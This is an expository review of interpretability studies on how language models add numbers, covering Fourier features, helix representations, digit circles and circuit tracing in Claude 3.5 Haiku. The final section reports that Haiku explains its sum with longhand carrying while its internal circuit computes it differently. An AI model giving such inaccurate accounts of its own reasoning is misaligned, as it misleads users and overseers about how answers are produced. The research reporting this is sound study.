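Removing the low frequencies ruins the MLPs' contribution but hardly affects attention's, while removing the high frequencies harms attention more and hardly affects the MLPs. The two nearly harmless cases act as controls because, for each band, the filter removes the same directions from attention as from the MLPs. The number of directions removed therefore can't explain the damage by itself.

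The errors had the predicted form. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in attention, the errors were all smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes its remainders.

The word "mainly" is necessary because the last column of the table doesn't fit a clean division. Removing high frequencies from attention lowers accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by fewer than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore also write remainders, which can partly compensate when attention's are removed. One example is the MLP in layer 33, whose output favors even numbers. Attention also contributes to the size of the answer,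 since removing low frequencies from attention as well as the MLPs lowers accuracy from 36 to 6 per cent. The first version of the paper attributed the approximation to the MLPs alone, and the final version adds that attention contributes.

A more serious limit is that the filter shows which components write a remainder in a form that affects the output, but not which ones compute it. An attention head could raise the scores of even numbers by copying a result that an earlier MLP had computed. To find where the remainder first appears, researchers would have to trace the heads' inputs as well as their outputs.

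### What pretraining supplies

GPT-2 XL already had a periodic code for numbers from its original training on ordinary text, before it was fine-tuned on the researchers' addition problems. The researchers applied the Fourier transform across the fine-tuned model's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, for the numbers from 0 to 520. They again found periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The model's embeddings from before fine-tuning had a similar pattern, as did those of two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and Microsoft's Phi-2.

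They then trained a network of the same design as GPT-2 XL on the addition problems alone, starting from random weights. It got 94.44 per cent of the test problems right, and neither its embeddings nor its layers' outputs had prominent high-frequency waves. Its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right ones, and frequently off by one, as we would expect from a network that estimates the size well but has no separate check on the last digit. The computation was also less spread out, with a single MLP, in layer 40, determining the prediction.

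For the most direct test, the researchers switched to the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Trained on addition from random weights, it got only 53.95 per cent of the test problems right. They then trained a new copy that used the pretrained model's token embeddings, which were kept frozen, while all the other weights started at random. This network learned faster and reached 100 per cent with each of five random seeds. The outputs of most of its layers now contained the periodic waves too. The layers had learned to use the pretrained embeddings by training on addition alone.

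This transplant shows that pretrained embeddings are enough for the small network to succeed. It is less clear that their periodic part is responsible, because the same embeddings also group numbers by size, and the transplant carried over both properties. Transplanting embeddings with the short periods filtered out would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The pattern in the embeddings would be weak evidence by itself, since a network can have these periods without representing remainders in a form a linear classifier can read. *Convergent Evolution*, a later paper by the same four researchers and a fifth, lists their 2024 paper among the studies that inferred too much from the periods alone. It also reports that transformers trained from scratch on sums of single-token numbers vary with the optimiser and the random seed, so the 2024 networks may have failed to develop periodic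 codes partly because of how they were trained.

### Models without fine-tuning

The filtering results come from one model trained for 50 passes on a narrow set of problems, with each pair of numbers appearing in only one of five similar wordings. The wording doesn't seem to matter much, since the scores had the same periodic structure when the researchers repeated the analysis with problems in the form "15,93+". They also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on multiplication, where it reached about 75 per cent accuracy, and found the same periods plus one of about 3.3. The restriction to single-token numbers is a more serious limitation. Zhou and colleagues expect models to use Fourier features for larger numbers as well, possibly as part of a more complicated strategy, but they did not test this.

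Zhou and colleagues also studied two models without fine-tuning, GPT-J and Phi-2, which could do the task only when the prompt contained four worked examples. In both, the outputs of the last 15 layers had the familiar periods. Most errors were again off by a multiple of 10, including 93 per cent of GPT-J's and 73 per cent of Phi-2's. For models whose activations were not public, the researchers could only count errors. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87 per cent of those of Google's PaLM-2. The researchers suspect that these models rely on Fourier features too. The error counts are weak evidence for this, because adding column by column and forgetting to carry also produces answers that are off by 10 or 100.

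Kantamneni and Tegmark regarded the evidence on larger models as preliminary and examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. In GPT-J they again found the periods 2, 5 and 10, in the residual stream at the number's own token. They used patching to show that a code built from periodic waves, whose shape they call a helix, carries the numbers used to compute the sum. Feucht and colleagues later changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B by altering its Fourier features in layer 18. Periodic features therefore also play a causal role in models without special training in addition.

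Later work gives less support to the split between MLPs and attention. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs compute the sum, including its remainders, and that most of the important attention heads only bring the two inputs to the last token. Five of the twenty most important heads write the answer to the output, but they take it from earlier MLPs. GPT-2 XL may work differently, and nobody has run the two methods on the same model. But if its heads behave like GPT-J's, the filtering experiments detected attention passing on remainders that the MLPs had already computed.

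## The number helix and the Clock algorithm in GPT-J and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to trace how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers, from the input tokens to the answer. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so each number and each answer was a single token. Llama got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent. They did most of the detailed work on GPT-J because its plain MLP neurons are easier to interpret than Llama's gated ones.

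"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that GPT-J stores each number as a point on a helix and adds two numbers by combining their points into the point for their sum. The evidence for the helix is much stronger than the evidence for this method of addition.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers up to about 360, took the residual stream after the first layer, and applied a Fourier transform across the numbers. They found the familiar peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with many long-period waves. The peak at 2 appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361, presumably because waves of period 2 fit evenly into only the first range. They acknowledge this limitation and rely on later experiments to justify including that period.

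The activations also have a part that doesn't repeat. The first principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99, then jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. This is one reason the study is limited to two-digit numbers.

To combine the line with the waves, the researchers describe the vector for a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

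An ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, combines one circle with a line. The researchers call this shape a generalized helix because it has four circles sharing one line. The matrix $C$ has nine columns, each a direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and $B(a)$ gives the position along each. Periods 2, 5 and 10 come from the spectrum. The researchers chose the fourth period, 100, partly because the wave with that period is large and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

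These are the terms for 39, for 25 and for their sum, with each circle's cosine and sine in brackets:

| Part of the helix | 39 | 25 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 39 | 25 | 64 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (0.309, −0.951) | (1, 0) | (0.309, −0.951) |
| Period 10 | (0.809, −0.588) | (−1, 0) | (−0.809, 0.588) |
| Period 100 | (−0.771, 0.637) | (0, 1) | (−0.637, −0.771) |

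The sine term for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine terms contribute. Adding the vectors for two numbers gives the correct sum only in the linear component, so the circular components need a method such as the Clock.

To find $C$ at each layer, the researchers compressed the activations at the first number's token to 100 principal components, fitted the nine terms by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full stream. The nine directions were mostly perpendicular, except that the sine of period 100 overlapped with the linear term. These two terms carry similar information, since the sine is positive for numbers below 50 and negative for numbers above it.

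### Patching in a fitted number

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched fitted points into the model. In a run on 71 + 25, for example, they would replace the vector at "71" with the formula's point for 39 and measure how much the logit of 64 rose. They averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with four alternatives: the actual vector from a run on 39, its first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial in $a$ with nine powers. The polynomial also has a linear term, so it tests whether a smooth curve that follows the number's size would be enough.

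They repeated the comparison on five other tasks. The table gives the rise in the right answer's logit at whichever layer it was largest.

| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
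| Remainder of $a/2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $x-a=0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the actual vector. Removing the line from the helix reduced the effect only slightly, so the circles contain most of the information the model uses. The polynomial had less than half the effect of the helix, with or without the line.

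On division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for $x$, the nine-term helix did worse than nine principal components, which are chosen only because the activations vary most along them. The result on the last task is the most informative, because the model only has to repeat $a$, and the helix still did much worse than the actual vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations may contain structure that the helix misses.

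For addition, though, the helix passed several further checks. When the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the other 20 per cent, it still outperformed the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions from the stream damaged addition about as much as removing the number's whole vector.

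They also ran a version of the continuity test that Olah had proposed for weekdays. They fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13 and so on up to 93 fell. Each was roughly in the right place, with 93 between 89 and 95.

### From two helices to one

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
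2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few more heads, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The second step has good causal support. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching the 20 most important ones restored 84 per cent of the effect of patching them all. The researchers then replaced these heads' outputs with simplified versions, allowing eleven heads to write only the helices of the two inputs and five to write only the helix of the sum, straight to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, could write all three helices. The 20 heads still kept almost 80 per cent of their combined effect. Only the four heads in layers 15 to 18 could be helping to build the sum, so most of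 that work must happen in the MLPs.

Patching eleven of the 28 MLPs restored 95 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. The researchers separated each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. MLPs 14 to 18 act mostly through later components, and the helix of the sum accounts for a growing share of their effect with each layer. From layer 19 on, the helix fits the outputs less well and the MLPs affect the logits more directly. At some layers, replacing the whole vector at the last token with the nine-term helix of the sum worked better than replacing it with its first 27 principal components. So GPT-J forms a helix for the answer, and later layers depend on it.

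The researchers next examined individual neurons. About 1 per cent of them, or 4,587, were enough for GPT-J to answer 80 per cent of the prompts while all the others stayed at their average values. For each of these neurons, they fitted the weighted sum that the neuron computes before its nonlinear function:

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t} c_t\,t+\sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}\,(t-d_{Tt})\right)$$

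Here $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, $T$ runs over the four periods, and the fit chooses the sizes $c$ and shifts $d$. In a causal test of the formulas as a whole, the researchers substituted them for the neurons' real inputs, and the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance.

The claim about which neurons read which helix is more indirect, because it is inferred from the sizes of the fitted terms. The terms for $a$ and $b$ dominate up to layer 18, and those for $a+b$ dominate afterwards, which agrees with the patching results.

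These results don't show how the models perform the addition. A neuron's weighted sum can pick up a wave in $a+b$ only if that wave is already in the residual stream, so the neurons' nonlinear functions must first create it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identity behind the Clock, but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. As with Mistral's weekdays, the Pizza algorithm or a large set of narrow rules could give the same result, and a rival account describes these same models in terms of such rules. I think the name "Clock" fits only loosely here, in that the model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$.

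The Clock also explains Llama less well than the other two models, although Llama is the best of the three at addition. A helix describes each input number well in all three models, but the helix of the sum describes Llama's last token considerably less well. The researchers suspect that gated MLPs make other algorithms possible. This explanation is slightly odd, because a gated MLP can multiply directly, which the Clock requires. In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni says that models probably combine several algorithms.

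### Why GPT-J is so often wrong by ten

When GPT-J gives a wrong sum, it is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether forgotten carries caused these errors. If so, the answers that are 10 too low should come mainly from problems whose last digits add up to 10 or more. Such problems were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other wrong answers.

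The scores for the possible answers suggest that GPT-J instead computes a usable helix for the sum but sometimes converts it into the wrong token. As in GPT-2 XL, answers 10 away from the right one also score highly. Scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why the model is more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors very well ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding numbers by their positions on this line is much less accurate than GPT-J's own addition. For answers up to 100, it gave the right result less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that even small deviations are enough to mistake one for another.

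### One circle per decimal digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, also started from the errors that models make. They found that a model asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, as though it had misread a digit. When they gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

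Llama showed a similar pattern when it had to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit. It was wrong on 8 per cent of the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit, 3 per cent for the tens and 6 per cent for the units. If it compared the numbers by size, 121 and 221 should be much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

Levy and Geva proposed that models store each decimal digit on its own circle, with the ten digits 36 degrees apart. They trained a probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. The next best base was 5, with 67 and 72 per cent, and no other base exceeded 16 per cent. Probes trained to place the whole number on one big circle almost always failed. The Llama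 result is more surprising because Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, whereas Mistral splits numbers into digits.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these circles by moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5. With the prompt "375 + 0 =", moving the tens digit should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, and a comparable edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but they note that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information may have been passed on before their edit at layer 3.

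### How far the two descriptions agree

Both accounts describe the last digit with a circle of period 10. They seem to differ on the tens digit. Levy and Geva's ideal circle puts 60 to 69 at a single point, 216 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of period 100 spreads the same numbers from 216 to 248.4 degrees.

A probe could hardly distinguish a circle with a separate point for each tens digit from a smooth circle with period 100. If the probe turns the smooth circle back by 16.2 degrees, the sixties run from 199.8 to 232.2 degrees, all nearer to the point for 6, at 216 degrees, than to the point for any other digit. The same holds for every other group of ten, so without noise the probe would identify the tens digit perfectly on the smooth circle too. The continuity test in GPT-J favours the smooth circle, though nobody has run that test on the models that Levy and Geva studied. Kantamneni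 and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

The main disagreement is about whether models work with a number's value. Levy and Geva argue that if they did, their wrong answers would cluster closely around the right one. That holds for a model that represents only the value. But a helix also represents the last digit, and if the model gets that digit right while misjudging the value, its answer will be off by a multiple of 10, as in GPT-2 XL. This explanation fits GPT-J's errors better than a misread digit does. Most of its wrong answers are off by exactly 10, whereas a misread tens digit could just as easily put them off by 30 or 50.

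The helix may also help explain why flipping a digit rarely worked. Changing 374 to 379 flips the number from even to odd, so a model with a circle of period 2 would be left with conflicting information after the edit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because changing 375 to 325 doesn't change the last digit or its circles, and that edit was no more successful.

Carrying can matter more when a model writes its answer one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model's final-layer activations form ten clusters, one for each possible next digit, and each cluster is divided according to the carry from the columns to the right. Most errors lie between neighbouring clusters, so the digit comes out one too high or too low.

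Wen and colleagues explain this with a continuous estimate of the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two columns add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column should be 1. If the estimate is noisy, the model will sometimes round it wrongly when the true value is near a whole number. The wrong digits are still close to the correct ones, as Levy and Geva would expect, but these errors come from the carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found no sign of carrying in GPT-J's errors. Both findings could be right because the tasks differ. GPT-J produces its answer in a single token, while Qwen has to decide the carry before it writes the lower digits.

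### Later tests of the helix

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, re-examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B with a stricter procedure. They studied addition and multiplication of numbers below 100, reading activations only at the final "=" token. For each of 108 quantities, such as an input, a carry or a digit of the answer, they checked whether a probe could find it, what shape its values formed, whether the shape belonged to that quantity or came from a related one, and whether the output depended on it.

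The shape was a ribbon or a torus in all 338 comparisons with a clear winner. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value, and a torus combines two circles of different periods. These results don't count against the generalized helix, because the only helix tested had a single period and the nine-term formula was not among the candidates. A torus also has more than one period, as that formula does. Kumar and colleagues see their shapes as refining the earlier account.

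Their results on ownership give more reason for caution. They removed the directions for related quantities from the activations and checked whether the evidence for a shape grew stronger. If it didn't, they called the shape inherited rather than owned. Inherited shapes made up 81 per cent of 1,330 cases, including every case for the digits of the answer and the carries. Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because the last digit of a sum depends entirely on the last digits of the inputs. Still, a researcher who finds a circle for the answer's last digit at the "=" token may be looking at the geometry of a related quantity. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as owned ones.

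The ablations again show a difference between the models. For addition, Kumar and colleagues removed all the directions that a probe had found for a quantity, and then only the five or fewer that the quantity's shape occupied.

| Model | Accuracy lost without the probe's directions | Accuracy lost without the shape's directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15.5 points | 6.7 points |
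| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |

These are averages over many quantities and layers, so we can infer little from them about any particular circle. But the shapes clearly matter least in Llama, where Kantamneni and Tegmark's account was also weakest. The timing also fits their account of GPT-J. Removing the directions at layer 4 changed almost nothing, as we would expect if the heads had not yet moved the inputs to the last token. The effect was largest at layer 14, where the MLPs are supposed to start building the sum.

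It is less clear whether the helix extends to newer models. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected that models which split numbers into digits would need additional algorithms. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied one such model, Google's Gemma 4 12B. They used a trained method, which assumed no particular shape, to find 22 directions near the end of the network that control the answer. Swapping the activations along these directions between two problems usually swapped the answers. They then kept only the 11 directions that best matched Fourier features. Such directions recovered 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 per cent in Gemma.

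Part of the reason may be that Gemma has to store later digits while it writes the first one. Of its 22 directions, 13 have almost no influence on the next digit. Juan and colleagues took two answers with the same first digit and swapped the activations along those 13 directions. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6 per cent of cases the second digit changed to that of the other answer.

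## Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition: an approximate sum and an exact last digit

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a shape in the models' number representations and then looked for a calculation that uses it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic started from the calculation instead. They split the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, into dictionary features and traced which features lead from "36+59=" to 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and the addition circuit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a range of tasks and examines the addition features in other kinds of text. According to both papers, Haiku estimates the size of the sum and, in parallel, looks up its last digit.

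### Building an attribution graph

A single MLP neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of a model's neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for all of Haiku's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features work like neurons that are seldom active. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features at that layer have the activations

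$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

where JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds a threshold and sets any other to zero. The transcoder then rebuilds the MLP's output at layer $\ell$ from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ close to the real MLP's output, while a penalty keeps the number of active features low. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

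Because the transcoder is only an approximation, the researchers corrected it separately for each prompt. They added whatever it had missed back in as fixed error terms. They also froze the attention weights, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its vectors, at their values from Haiku's own run. The corrected version, which they call a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. Its features now influence each other only through weighted sums, so the input to a feature $t$ is

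$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The prompt's tokens and the error terms add to the sum in the same way.

An attribution graph shows each term of these sums as an arrow and ends at the logits of the possible answers. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the features that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

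### A map of 10,000 sums

Addition lets researchers label features more exactly than they could by reading the text that activates them. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on "calc: a+b=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and it answered all 10,000 correctly. For each feature, they plotted its activity at the "=" token on a square grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. This operand plot completely describes the feature within this range of sums.

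A feature that depends on only one of the numbers appears as stripes parallel to an axis. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal stripes, because all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal. Thin stripes ten apart belong to a last digit, and one broad band belongs to an approximate size. The features differ both in how precise they are and in the part they play in the calculation:

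| Kind of feature | What it responds to | Shape on the plot | Examples for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | A property of one number | Stripes parallel to an axis | "Add something ending in 9", "add something near 57" |
| Lookup table | A property of each number | A grid of points, or a patch | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9", "near 36 plus near 60" |
| Sum | A property of the total | Diagonal stripes | "Ends in 5", "near 92", "ends in 95" |

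The researchers used the plots to correct some of their own labels. They had labeled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5, because they had relied only on passages of text, where a number ending in 5 usually came next. The two are easy to tell apart on the grid. A feature for every sum ending in 5 would be active for 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, including 31 + 54, but the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 in only 100 pairs.

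### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the exact path starts with features for the last digits of the two numbers. These activate features at the "=" token, such as "add something ending in 9", which activate the lookup feature for 6 and 9. The lookup feature then activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The approximate path starts with features for the rough size of each number. These activate "add" features, such as "add something near 57", and then a lookup feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates "the sum is near 92". Each feature covers a range of numbers, so it doesn't matter that the centres of the ranges don't add up exactly. Ameisen and colleagues split the approximate path into low-precision and moderate-precision paths, so their full diagram has three paths.

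The paths meet in the last layers. Features for sums near 92 raise the logits of all nearby numbers, and features for sums ending in 5 raise 85, 95, 105 and so on. Only 95 gets the full increase from both. Together, the two sets of features also activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which supports the same answer. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar split in GPT-2 XL, between broad waves for size and short waves for remainders.

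The lookup features are necessary because a feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input is one contribution from the first number, $u$, plus one from the second, $v$. Whatever these contributions are, it must be true that

$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)]$$

Suppose a feature is meant to be active whenever the sum is 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then both exceed its threshold. These two inputs have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must exceed the threshold too, and the feature will also be active for a sum that isn't 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It means the model needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers to the "=" token and representing a property of their sum.

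A lookup feature can provide that step because it covers a single combination. If a last digit of 6 in the first number and a last digit of 9 in the second each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature becomes active only when both are present. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then collect the outputs of several lookup features, including those for 6 and 9 and for 7 and 8. The threshold combines the two inputs, a job done by multiplication in the Clock algorithm. The model has only 100 pairs of last digits to learn, or 55 if their order doesn't matter. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the way many people memorise the addition table for one-digit numbers.

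### Why an approximate sum is enough

Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one number with each last digit. If the approximate path narrows the sum to the numbers from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact.

As with the broad wave in GPT-2 XL, the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum, assuming that the model picks the nearest number with the right last digit. If that digit is 5, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the model would pick 95.

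Rounding both inputs to the nearest ten would not always be precise enough to identify the sum, even with the exact last digit. It turns 36 + 59 into 40 + 60, and 100 is halfway between 95 and 105, which both end in 5. Rounding to the nearest five always works, because each number moves by at most 2 and the total by at most 4. This may be why Haiku has a path of moderate precision besides the very rough one. The researchers found similar but less precise features in a smaller, 18-layer model, which got 98.6 per cent of the sums right. They suggest that the lower precision may explain its errors.

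The scheme has no separate step for carrying. In longhand addition, 6 + 9 makes 15, and the 1 must be carried because the tens column contains only the 3 and the 5. Haiku's exact path keeps the 5 and drops the 1. Its approximate path uses the full sizes of 36 and 59, so its estimate already includes the 6 and the 9. Replacing 59 with 52 would leave the tens digits the same but lower the estimate by about 7, to near 85. The nearest number ending in 8 would then be 88, which is the correct sum for this problem with no carry.

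A worse estimate would again make the answer wrong by exactly ten. For 48 + 37, which is 85, an estimate of 79 would give 75, the nearest number ending in 5. That looks like a forgotten carry, and the same error could occur in a sum without a carry. An estimate of 79 for 41 + 32, which is 73, would give 83. Haiku, unlike GPT-J, made no such errors on the 10,000 sums.

### Suppressing one path at a time

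The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it against Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of the activations in one group of features at a time and recorded the effects on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either number also suppressed the rest of the exact path, including the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the approximate path and did not affect the exact one.

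The answers changed in a partly predictable way. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a last digit of 6, Haiku output 98 with high confidence. The answer stayed in the nineties, as we would expect with the estimate intact, and ended in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits.

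In another experiment, directly suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. This suggests that the approximate path is precise enough, since it only has to narrow the sum to within ten.

Some of these results are not independent confirmation, because with attention frozen, suppressing a feature will almost certainly weaken the features that take direct input from it. The informative results are the effects on features further along the path and, above all, on the answer. The researchers also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect, and they reversed features because setting them to zero often had too little effect.

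To see whether the circuit extends beyond this one sum, Ameisen and colleagues examined the direct connections between features through the residual stream. These connections are the same for every prompt because they depend only on what the first feature writes and what the second reads. They are usually hard to interpret, since two features can be strongly connected even if they are never active together. The researchers avoided most of this problem by keeping only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense and followed the same order, from add features to lookup tables to sums. Almost no feature represented the complete answer before the very last layers.

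Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings complementary to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark. The precise and approximate features resemble features derived from circles with short and long periods, respectively. Some features, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, don't fit this description. Ameisen and colleagues also concede that the transcoder may not divide the computation in the simplest way, and that some of its less important features may be artefacts of periodic number representations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the addition circuit to illustrate how finely transcoder features can split a computation. The two Anthropic papers don't establish what shape Haiku's number representations have underneath these features.

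### The same feature in citations and astronomical tables

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues found that the next number in these texts was often the result of an unstated sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. In a table of business costs, the figures rose by nearly $9,000 a row, from $26,880 to $35,820, so the relevant sum is presumably 26 + 9, in thousands.

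The feature was often active in academic citations, just before the year. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year of any volume is therefore 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for this citation contained five features that the researchers recognised from simple sums. These combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

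The researchers then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the same component in both settings. The experiment doesn't show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies the numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues describe explaining this as a challenge for future work.

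Sometimes a sum is one step in a longer calculation. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum, but they also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. Other features respond to the type of expression and promote this second use when there is more to calculate. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a hint that the model has a general way to reuse the same lookup tables. This evidence comes from a graph for one prompt, so it is much weaker than the evidence from the citation example.

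### Claude's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and then asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. Haiku described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the attribution graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same input, add, lookup and sum features as before.

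According to the researchers, the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe longhand addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out that such texts don't show the model how to calculate an answer in its activations, so it has to develop its own strategy for calculating.

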